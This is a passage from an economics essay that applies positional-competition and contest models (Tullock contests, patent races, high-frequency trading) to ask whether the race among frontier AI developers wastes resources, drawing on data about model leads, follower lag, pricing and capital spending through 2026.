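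The study's survey asked how much various factors counted in promotion decisions. Bleakley (1997) reports in *Observations*, a Boston Federal Reserve newsletter, that partners put the quality of an associate's work first and willingness to work hard second. But quality is difficult to judge, partly because no partner knows every associate well and groups within a firm campaign for their favorites. About a third of the partners considered hours a very important sign of quality. Associates considered hours the most important factor in promotion.

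Associates may therefore have been working long hours to send a signal that mattered less to partners than the associates believed. The ratings are better evidence that hours serve as a signal than that the hours are excessive. Clients paid for those hours, which presumably produced some legal work.

A separate poll suggests that many associates would have liked to work less. In ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, 84.2% of 2,377 respondents said they would take less pay in exchange for fewer billable hours. Most were willing to cut their pay by the same percentage as their workload, according to Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007). The poll was online and unscientific, and unhappy lawyers were probably more likely to answer it.

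Under the rat-race explanation, a firm has a reason not to offer shorter hours on its own, because doing so would attract the lawyers who least wanted to work hard, and its partners don't want to hire them. One Los Angeles lawyer told the ABA Journal that lowering the hours requirement for all his firm's associates would not work, but he gave a simpler reason, which was that the people it recruited mostly wanted top pay and engaging work.

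Barlevy and Neal (2017), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, explain the long hours differently. They note that every associate in the model of Landers and colleagues eventually becomes a partner, whereas real firms dismiss many associates. In Barlevy and Neal's model, nobody knows at the start who would make a good partner. Associates who handle more work give the firm more evidence of their ability, so heavy workloads help it find excellent partners, which can be worth the strain on associates.

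Data on lawyers' careers fit the audition account. After about ten years in private firms, lawyers who leave the partnership track cut their hours sharply, even though their hourly pay often rises. This suggests that they had been working long hours for the chance of promotion. The rat-race account does not directly address who leaves. Both accounts predict that associates will complain about their hours, so the ABA Journal poll does not help decide between them.

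### Other kinds of competition

The suits and the extra year of study are examples of positional competition, which people easily confuse with other kinds of rivalry.

| Kind of competition | Example | What extra effort does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market competition | Two bakeries compete for a town's customers | One bakery may lose sales, but customers get better or cheaper bread |
| Positional competition | Applicants for one job buy better suits | The suits change, at most, who gets the job |
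| Zero-sum conflict | Friends play poker for money | The winners gain exactly what the losers lose |
| Commons problem | Many boats share a fishing ground | Each catch leaves fewer fish for other boats and for next year |
| Race for a discovery | Two laboratories look for the same vaccine | The vaccine may arrive sooner, but the laboratories repeat much of each other's work |

Hirsch described positional competition as a zero-sum game, which Tyssedal considers only roughly right. Supply can often grow a little, as when a suburb has room for a few more houses. But the total is usually negative once the cost of competing is included, because one applicant's success offsets another's failure and the applicants have still paid for their suits.

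Frank has compared the market for hedge fund managers to a crowded gold field, where a newcomer mostly finds gold that someone else would have found. The Cato Institute's *Robert Frank's Strange Case for Taxing the Rich* replies that a commons has no owner, whereas the people who hire fund managers own their money and can decide whether a manager is worth the fee. This is good reason to think that investors don't knowingly waste their money, but it doesn't settle whether society gains, because an investor will pay for profits that would otherwise have gone to another investor.

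A single rivalry can combine several of these kinds of competition. Two laboratories looking for the same vaccine race to discover it, compete for the same few scientists, and may later compete for customers on price. AI developers could also be competing in several ways at once, so it makes sense to examine their rewards one at a time.

### Objections to the theory

People differ in how much they care about rank, and some economists think markets can handle the difference. Frank himself described how this might work inside companies. Someone who enjoys being the best in the office can accept less pay than their work is worth, while a colleague at the bottom gets a little more than theirs is worth, as compensation for low rank. Anyone who dislikes the arrangement can look for work elsewhere. As this theory predicts, pay within firms varies less than productivity.

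But such sorting works only if people can leave. Frank points out that a family that refuses to match its neighbors' spending on housing may have to send its children to a below-average school, even if it envies no one. His *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that many positional externalities impose real economic costs like this one, not only hurt feelings.

Differences between people also make limits harder to agree on. In the house example, every family would gain if nobody built. But *Cardinal Sins?* analyzes a model in which people have different incomes, and finds that the best outcome for society as a whole can leave the rich worse off than under competition. So people who are winning a wasteful competition may reasonably oppose ending it.

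Another objection is that rivalry for rank can produce useful things. Bates (2012), reviewing Frank's book *The Darwin Economy*, says that losses from this rivalry should be weighed against the technological progress that Adam Smith thought it encouraged. McClure and Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, complain that Frank's analysis leaves out how capitalism turns luxuries into necessities over time. People who buy an expensive new device partly to show off may be paying for the development that later makes it cheap.

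This objection is strong when the competitors are inventing something, but not when they are buying suits. Even a useful by-product can cost more than it is worth. In the assembly-line example, the able workers' extra effort cost $10 and added only $8 of output.

Calling a good positional is also not enough to show that effort spent on it is wasted. The effort is wasted only if what people give up is worth more than the part of the benefit that remains when everyone competes. If the free time that each family gave up for its extra room had been worth only $40, every family could have built one and been $35 better off, even though housing would have been just as positional.

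Competition for rank may also produce useful information about who is best suited to a job. Tyssedal notes that if the ten applicants for three jobs all had the same education, employers would need some other way to choose, which might be better or worse. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) compares a labor market in which workers use resources to prove their ability with one in which nobody does. In the standard textbook case, workers use up half of what they gain from proving themselves. Even so, the information can be worth more than the resources used if workers' abilities differ widely, because it lets employers invest in each worker more sensibly. An extra exam could easily justify the candidates' effort if it picks out a much better surgeon, but not if it only decides between two equally good ones.

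## How contests waste resources, and how much

The prisoner's dilemma shows that rivals can all end up worse off, but not how much they will spend relative to the value of what they are competing for. Economists study that question with contest models, in which rivals spend resources they cannot recover to improve their chance of winning a prize. Rent dissipation is the rivals' total spending as a share of the prize's value. If two companies spend a total of $50 million pursuing a contract worth $100 million, they dissipate half of its value.

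### A prize that works like a raffle

The standard model is the Tullock contest, which the American economist Gordon Tullock described in 1980. Rivals spend money to compete, and losers do not get it back. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, as in a raffle where someone who buys 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30% chance.

Suppose the prize is worth V to each of n identical rivals. A rival that spends x, when everyone together spends X, has an expected profit of

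V × x/X − x

It will keep raising its spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. That happens when V × (X − x)/X² = 1. Identical rivals all spend the same amount, so X = nx, and the equation becomes

x = V(n − 1)/n²

Together they spend n times as much, or V(n − 1)/n. If the prize is worth 100, the results are as follows.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to keep |
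|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

When two companies compete and one spends 25, the other expects a profit of 25 if it also spends 25, 24.4 if it spends 20, and 24.5 if it spends 30, so neither has a reason to change. If they agreed to spend only 5 each, each would expect a profit of 45. But this is another prisoner's dilemma, because either could raise its expected profit to 60 by spending 15 instead.

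As more rivals join a contest, each spends less but their total spending rises. A company that cuts its budget after new competitors arrive may therefore be in a more wasteful contest than before.

Frankel and Kartik reach the same formula, (n − 1)/n, for one kind of tournament in which candidates spend resources to prove their ability and only the best one wins. They also find that waste falls when there are more prizes. With the same number of competitors, a market that rewards the top five developers should therefore waste less than one that rewards only the first.

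### When a small lead decides everything

In a raffle, spending twice as much as a single opponent gives you a two-in-three chance of winning. In other contests, outspending an opponent can improve your odds by more or less than this. Economists usually model the difference by raising each rival's spending to a power, r, before calculating each rival's share of the total, which is their chance of winning. If two equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, the model predicts that each will spend rV/4.

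| r | Chance of winning if you spend twice as much as your opponent | Each spends on a prize of 100 | Left over for the two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5 | 75 |
| 1 | 67% | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 80% | 50 | 0 |

Contestants waste less in a noisy contest, where extra spending does little to improve their chances of winning. If customers can barely tell two products apart, for example, neither company gains much by making its own slightly better, so both have less reason to spend.

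The all-pay auction is the other extreme, because the highest spender always wins and everyone pays. When two rivals compete for a prize of 100, neither can safely settle on a fixed amount. If one spends 60, the other should spend 61, and so on up to 100, at which point the other would do better to spend nothing. In equilibrium, each therefore picks an amount at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. Their combined spending averages 100, the full value of the prize, but it is sometimes higher, as when one spends 90 and the other 80.

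Rivals waste less when they are unevenly matched. If one rival could get only 60 from the same prize, it would stay out 40% of the time, because it could not profitably outbid a stronger opponent willing to spend up to 60. Their combined spending would fall from 100 to 48 on average, and the stronger rival would keep an expected profit of 40. Two evenly matched developers may therefore waste more than a clear leader and a distant second.

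Rising marginal costs, where each improvement is more expensive than the last, also reduce waste in a raffle-style contest. If doubling your effort quadruples your costs, the effect is the same as halving r, and two rivals spend 12.5 each instead of 25. Rising marginal costs don't reduce waste in an all-pay auction, where only the ranking counts, because rivals produce less effort but spend just as much on it. Frankel and Kartik find the same for signaling, where a harder exam makes candidates study to a lower standard without reducing the share of their gains that they use up. Diminishing returns to spending therefore don't guarantee less waste if all customers choose the best product.

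### Counting everyone else

These calculations count only the rivals' gains and losses. Let b be the benefit that each extra dollar of spending brings to other people, and h the harm it does them. If the size of the prize is fixed, extra spending only affects who gets it, so an extra dollar costs the rivals as a group $1. Everyone else gains b − h, so the spending is wasteful for society only if b − h is less than 1.

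If three more companies join a two-company contest for a prize of 100, total spending rises from 50 to 80. The companies as a group then keep 20 instead of 50. Whether society loses depends on how much the extra 30 in spending benefits people outside those companies.

| | b | h | Rivals | Everyone else | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research that others can use | 1.5 | 0.2 | −30 | +39 | +9 |
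| Research that mostly stays secret | 0.9 | 0.2 | −30 | +21 | −9 |

Transfers also count toward b. When companies bid against each other for engineers who would have done the same work anyway, the extra pay is a transfer. If such pay made up 40 cents of every dollar in the second case, b would rise from 0.9 to 1.3, and the extra spending would benefit society.

Each extra dollar also tends to bring less benefit as spending grows. Suppose that the benefit to other people falls steadily, from $2 for the first dollar to $1 for the fiftieth and 40 cents for the eightieth, and that the spending does no harm. If five companies spend $80 in total, others gain $96, for a net gain of $16. If the companies had stopped at $50, the net gain would have been $25. The spending is worthwhile overall, but the last $30 is wasteful because it brings others only $21.

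The test works best for harm that grows steadily with spending and falls on outsiders, such as pollution from power plants. A catastrophe that would also hurt the rivals could change how they behave, so models of AI races treat it as a separate hazard.

### Patent races

In a patent race, companies compete to make a discovery, and the first to succeed gets the exclusive right to profit from it. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each company makes one investment at the start. A bigger investment makes an early discovery more likely, but the timing remains uncertain. Loury found that companies invest too much because each ignores that its success would make its rivals' work worthless. If anyone can enter the race, too many companies do. Their competition does bring the discovery forward, so its cost has to be weighed against the time saved.

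A simplified example shows why too many laboratories enter a patent race. Suppose a laboratory can spend $30 million for a 50% chance of finding a drug worth $100 million. One laboratory is a good investment, with an expected gain of $20 million. A second raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50% to 75%. This adds $25 million in expected value but costs $30 million, so society is $5 million worse off. The second laboratory will still enter because it expects to make a profit. If both succeed, each has an even chance of being first, so the second laboratory has a 37.5% chance of getting the patent and an expected profit of $7.5 million. Entry is profitable because the second laboratory sometimes takes a prize that the first would have won.

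If the drug brought patients $40 million in benefits beyond what they paid for it, the second laboratory would be worth having, because it would add $35 million in expected value at a cost of $30 million. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* makes the general point that some duplication is justified when success is uncertain, but competition can produce too much of it.

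Races can also move too fast. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research can push innovation past the best level for society. Suppose two companies are due to finish the same invention in five years, and the winner will earn $10 million a year for ten years. Either could finish a year early by spending another $30 million. A company that does this alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%, which is worth $50 million to it. If both do it, each still has a 50% chance, and together they have spent an extra $60 million to get an invention that earns $10 million a year one year sooner.

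Even $60 million could be a bargain for a vaccine that saved thousands of lives a year, although it would cost less if just one company hurried to develop it.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz also found that competitors may be too reluctant to try research methods that might fail. A company that tries an unusual method may lose to one that makes slightly faster progress with a familiar method, so every company may choose the familiar one. But duplication isn't inevitable. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, studied two companies choosing between a traditional method and a new one that might not work. The companies make the same choices as they would in a cartel if they are equally good at exploiting the new method or if there is no patent protection. Otherwise, they duplicate each other's work on the new method too much.

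### Stolen customers and shared knowledge

In theory, research competition may or may not be wasteful on balance. When a company improves its product, it may take customers from a rival, which economists call business stealing. This raises the value of research to the company relative to its value to society, while spillovers that benefit other companies lower it.

The effects of technology spillovers and market rivalry are hard to separate because a company's competitors often use similar technology. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separately measures how close American companies were in technology and in the markets they served. A phone maker and a maker of medical scanners, for example, may rely on similar chips but have no customers in common. If the scanner maker does better after the phone maker spends more on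 research, the likely reason is a spillover. To check that research spending was causing these effects, the paper uses changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others.

Spillovers turned out to be much larger than business stealing. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the return to society from additional research and development is at least twice the return to the company that pays for it. By this measure, companies do too little research. Small companies produced lower returns for society because they tended to work in technological niches, where fewer others could use what they learned.

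Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the analysis to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* and found that the result still held, with the ratio of social to private returns rising from about three to about four. Spillovers also seem to have increased between 1995 and 2004, a period that includes the telecom boom and crash.

This is the strongest general evidence against assuming that a research race is wasteful. But it is an average across many companies and kinds of research, so some races could still be very wasteful. Much of the money in the AI race also goes into data centers, whose computing power, unlike an idea, can serve only one user at a time. The estimates would apply best to research that developers publish or that their rivals can copy.

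### Races with many rounds

Developers release one model after another, so a contest with a single round of spending leaves out much of how they compete. In a longer contest, a rival who falls behind may give up. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much two rivals spend, relative to the value of the prize, when they fight a series of battles and only the overall winner gets anything.

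Suppose two rivals compete in a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning a battle equals its share of the spending on that battle. If they win one battle each, both spend 25 on the third, and each has an expected net gain of 25. In the second battle, the leader gets 100 if it wins and a position worth 25 if it loses, so it has 75 at stake. The laggard has only 25 at stake, because winning would only bring it level. The leader spends about 14, the laggard spends about 5, and the leader wins three times out of four. Over the whole contest, the rivals together spend 64 on average.

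Economists call this the discouragement effect. The laggard gives up because it has so little to gain, and the leader can then win with little effort. Deng and colleagues prove that rivals keep at least some minimum share of the prize, rather than using it all up in the competition, however long the contest lasts. This holds both in a best-of-any-number contest and in a tug-of-war, where a rival wins by getting a set number of battles ahead. In both formats an early win counts as much as a late one, so a lead can build up until the other side stops trying.

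The result changes if leads do not last. Suppose the prize goes to the first rival to win a set number of battles in a row. A single loss wipes out the leader's progress, which gives the laggard a reason to keep fighting. As the required streak gets longer, spending approaches the full value of the prize. Deng and colleagues show that this happens in general when each rival is almost certain, at some point, to reach a position where it can expect to gain almost nothing. This means that whoever leads will almost certainly lose the lead before the end.

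They apply this to technology with a model of market competition. One company starts as the leader, and shifts in the market repeatedly reopen the competition. Each time, the leader needs to win only one battle to stay in front, while the challenger must win several in a row to replace it. Whoever leads after the last round gets the prize. The figures below are for raffle-style battles, a shift in every round and a prize of 100.

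| Rounds | Total spending if the challenger needs two straight wins | Total spending if it needs three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 3 |
| 10 | 90 | 26 |
| 50 | 91 | 77 |
| 200 | 91 | 99.5 |

A stronger advantage for the leader saves money at first, because the challenger barely tries. But over enough rounds even a well-protected leader will lose its place, and the rivals end up spending a larger share of the prize's value on the contest than they would have if the leader had been weaker. Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster, for example, dominated their markets until the technology changed.

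So frequent changes at the top of the AI industry could be a sign that the leading companies are using up most of what they hope to win, and would not show that the race is healthy. How much they use up depends partly on the number of rounds, and they would use up much less if one company won after two or three. Rivals in the model also earn nothing until the end, while an AI developer that leads for a year collects a year's revenue.

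### A race measured in microseconds

Stock trading is a rare case where a race like this can be measured directly. Contracts linked to the S&P 500 index trade in Chicago, and funds that track the same index trade elsewhere. When the price in Chicago jumps, anyone still offering the fund at the old price is selling too cheaply. Fast traders rush to buy, while the seller rushes to cancel the offer.

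Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on exchanges processing orders one at a time as they arrive. Even if every trader sees the news at the same moment, whoever acts on it first gets the profit. Firms therefore have a reason to keep getting faster, and they have spent money on microwave links, undersea cables, specialized hardware and highly skilled engineers. The race to profit from price gaps between S&P 500 futures and funds that track the index was alone worth about $75 million a year. The paper argues for processing orders in batches instead, perhaps every tenth of a second, to remove that incentive.

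Ordinary market records show only the trades that succeed, so they leave out the losers of these races. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange from 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel.

| Finding | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average large company's shares | 537 |
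| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume in large companies | about 22% |
| Average value of winning one race | about £2 |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Total value of the races in Britain | about £60 million a year |
| Total value worldwide, for shares only | about $5 billion a year |

The races act like a tax of about half a cent on every $100 traded. Sellers charge everyone slightly more because a faster trader might buy at their old price before they can update it. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. Their worldwide figure is less certain because it extends the London results to other markets. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under alternative assumptions.

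The $5 billion is the size of the prize, not the amount wasted. A fast trader's gain from trading with a slow one is a transfer, which turns into waste as firms spend it on becoming faster than each other. Six equal firms competing as in Tullock's raffle would spend five-sixths of the prize, or about $4.2 billion. A speed race is closer to an all-pay auction, since the first message to arrive nearly always wins, and equal firms would then spend all $5 billion. The actual amount is probably lower because some firms are better at competing on speed and keep part of the prize as profit.

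A price that adjusts a few millionths of a second sooner seems to benefit no one else, so b for this spending is probably close to zero. The broader move from trading floors to computers did make trading much cheaper for investors, but most of that improvement had come by the mid-2000s, when firms still measured the speed race in thousandths of a second.

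## Do the rewards of frontier AI depend on rank?

In the speed races on the London Stock Exchange, the second message to arrive usually earns nothing. Competition among AI developers is less harsh, since several of them have paying customers at once. How much more first place is worth than second depends on the prize. Developers compete for market share and to be the first to build AI that passes some threshold, such as AGI, while governments want an advantage over other states. For all three prizes, the value of being first depends heavily on how long the lead lasts.

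### How long a lead lasts

The research organization Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and seventeen models held the lead between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

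Companies lose the lead less often than models do, because the next leading model can come from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. OpenAI also made five of the six models with the longest leads.

Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, so some of these changes may be measurement error. The leading models are often very close. On Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, Anthropic's top model was rated 1,503 in March 2026, OpenAI's 1,481 and DeepSeek's 1,424, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61%.

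### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag by asking how long ago the leaders had a model as good as the follower's best one today. Epoch AI did this for open-weight models in early 2026. The US government's AI testing center, CAISI (2026), tested a single Chinese model. A blogger made a similar estimate for another (scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), and the most recent figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

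| Follower | Date | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days | Raschka |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. CAISI got eight months by including tests that developers could not have prepared for. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate.

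The lag also varies by task. Kimi K3 beat the best American models at building web pages, which prompted the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers asked the model to exploit 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

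These estimates compare released models, but leading developers can hold models back. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, though it may not have been the final version. The public got Fable 5, which had similar scores, on June 9. Counting that head start of about three and a half months would nearly double a four-month lag, although followers have unreleased models too.

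Backward-looking comparisons can also hide how far the leaders have since advanced. In July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview nine to eleven months after its limited release in April. They seem to have needed less time, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, a successor to Fable 5, after about seven months, although on a different index. The lag could still grow. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

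### Why followers catch up, and why they rarely overtake

Part of the reason is that methods spread between companies. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that even secrecy gives limited protection. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. But o1's release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later.

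Followers can also train on a leader's outputs, a practice known as distillation, so each advance by the leader gives them better material to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

But copying may not make up for a shortage of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. A fourfold cut, for example, would only shrink a tenfold disadvantage to a 2.5-fold one. Leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish their methods.

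Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills learned on the job. AI falls somewhere in between, because ideas spread much faster than data centers. This may be why a few rich developers so often overtake one another for first place, while poorer ones stay a few months behind.

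### Market share

Customers switch AI models readily. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) estimates that a model keeps between just under 10% and about 40% of its customers after five months, compared with roughly 90% for business software and about 80% for Facebook and Instagram. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. These figures overstate how easily developers lose business, since many customers who leave a model move to the same developer's next one. Still, a developer that falls behind can't count on customers staying out of habit.

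Rank matters more when a temporary lead attracts capital and staff for the next model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Early-career researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. But it is hard to tell whether leading brings in the money or results from it. Meta was behind, but it was rich enough to hire researchers away from Anthropic and OpenAI.

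But many buyers don't need the best model. In August 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for Claude Sonnet 5. In *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026), a Los Angeles entrepreneur said GLM-5.2 was as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily work. Eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Yet the leading companies still took most of the money, and Chinese models received the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 categories of work.

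AI models also have weak network effects. A social network becomes more useful as your friends join it, which makes it hard to leave, but a chatbot is about as useful however many other people use it. A developer that wins customers with a better model can therefore lose them to a rival.

Market share is positional because the shares always add up to 100%. Revenue is much less positional in a growing market. A developer whose share fell from 50% to 40% while total spending tripled would earn 2.4 times as much. Commercial rewards depend on rank, but less than they would if all customers bought the top model or the market had stopped growing.

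### The American price cuts of 2026

Price cuts are further evidence of what a lead is worth. In August 2026 OpenAI announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other on September 22. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than its predecessor. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the promotional rate for GPT-5.6.

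The price cuts suggest that being ahead earns a company less than many investors expected. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 performed as well as its flagship Fable 5.1, which was only three weeks old. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said the price war was making it harder for both companies to profit from AI. He noted that they were cutting the prices of their most expensive models as well as introducing cheaper ones, so even the top of the market faced competition.

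But the cuts do not show that the developers' effort was wasted. Both companies said they were passing on savings from more efficient models. Suppose a developer charges $10 for work that costs it $4, then finds a way to do the work for $2 and lowers its price to $5. The customer gains $5 and the developer loses $3 of profit. The $2 difference is a real saving in chips and electricity. As in the Chinese price war, profits can fall while everyone else gains. This does not settle whether those gains justify the cost of developing the models.

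The timing is also weaker evidence of matching than it looks. Neither company could have built a new model in a few hours, so both must already have been planning cheaper ones. They may have chosen the day in response to each other, but both also had other reasons to offer cheaper models, because customers wanted lower bills and had cheap open-weight alternatives.

### Being first to a threshold

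The strongest reason to care about rank is that the developer in the lead when AI becomes able to do most AI research might be too far ahead to catch by the time competitors reach the same threshold. Its systems would help it build better systems, which would speed up the research further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how this could extend to designing and producing chips, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

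This can happen even if the lead, measured in months, doesn't grow. Suppose two developers follow the same path, with one always six months behind, and capability is a quantity that can double.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

A six-month lead that matters little today could matter a great deal during very fast progress. But if progress then slows, the follower catches up six months later. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to find methods the follower could not reproduce, or use those six months to stop the follower.

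Some evidence suggests that AI is starting to speed up its own development. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added code that would normally take a very large effort on about 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This is a sign of faster programming, which is only one part of research. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the advantage to leading developers was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years.

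Arbel and Tokson doubt that the process would produce a lasting lead. Returns to computing power diminish, so a developer has to multiply its chips to get the same improvement again. Factories and power plants also take time to build. However, a leader that kept its best systems for its own research would prevent followers from distilling those systems' outputs, which has been one of the best ways to keep up.

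The leader also has to be ahead when the threshold is reached. If first place keeps changing every few weeks, a lead in one year is weak evidence of who will be ahead then. Developers don't agree on where the threshold is, so they could also disagree about whether anyone had crossed it.

Being first is completely positional, since only one developer can do it. The value of being first is much less certain. If a second developer can reach the same capability six months later, the first gets six months of extra sales and some prestige. The first developer gets nearly all the rewards if it can keep everyone else out.

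### Advantage between states

American officials have talked about AI as though the winner would keep its advantage. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The military version of the argument is that far more capable AI could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, perhaps by locating its submarines or making missile defenses nearly perfect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligent AI devised them. Other skeptics expect spies to steal the technology before it confers a lasting advantage. Graylin points out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a state could make its lead permanent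 only by conquering or disabling its rival, or by threatening it into submission.

A military lead also depends on getting new models into use. Graylin notes that approving a model for sensitive American military work can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that planners of operations in Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. One developer's three-month lead over another could easily disappear during such a delay. But governments can speed up approvals in an emergency, and some capabilities are useful almost immediately.

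Hacking is the clearest example. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to use the best models to fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good ones. AISI estimates that this gap has shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Even a temporary lead can therefore benefit people other than the leader.

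Military advantage is highly positional because it depends on how one side's forces compare with the other's. If two rivals both become twice as good at attacking each other, neither is safer. Most economic and medical benefits are not positional. An American patient who gets a better diagnosis from AI loses nothing when a Chinese patient gets one too.

Influence over other countries is partly positional, but the country with the best model doesn't necessarily win it. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's strategy of relying on the most advanced models may be losing ground to cheaper open ones. A country's models could have the highest test scores while much of the world builds on its rival's technology.

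### Racing on expectations

Developers spend according to what they expect to win, so they can race even if being first turns out to be worth little. Suppose two equal developers each believe there is a 5% chance that first place is worth $10 trillion, because it brings a lasting advantage, and a 95% chance that it is worth $50 billion. The expected prize is $547.5 billion, and more than 90% of that comes from the unlikely outcome.

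In a raffle-style contest between two equal rivals, each spends a quarter of the expected prize, or about $137 billion. If they knew that first place was worth only $50 billion, each would spend $12.5 billion. Heavy spending therefore shows that developers think rank might matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that they are right. It also wouldn't prove that they were foolish, since even a small chance of a huge prize can justify spending a lot.

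There is also reason for some caution about claims that AI competition is winner-take-all. Graylin argues that the loudest supporters of this idea are AI companies and their investors, who have a commercial interest in government funding and light regulation. They may believe it, and they may be right, but the claim serves that interest either way.

Believing in a race can also help create one. Arbel and Tokson describe how each country sees the other's investment as preparation for dominance and invests more in response. A government that privately doubted the prize might still join if it thought its rival believed in it. Convincing both sides that leads are short could slow this cycle without any change in the technology, but only if each knew the other had been convinced.

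## What the extra spending on frontier AI yields

Calling the AI race involution implies that developers raise their spending because their rivals do, and that society gets less from the increase than it costs. The figures for 2026 give some support to the first claim. The second is harder to check, because the benefits of AI as a whole are much easier to see than the benefits of getting it a few months sooner.

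### How fast the effort has risen

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made capital investments totaling more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They also raised their investment plans during the year.

| | 2026 spending planned in January | Planned in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
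| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

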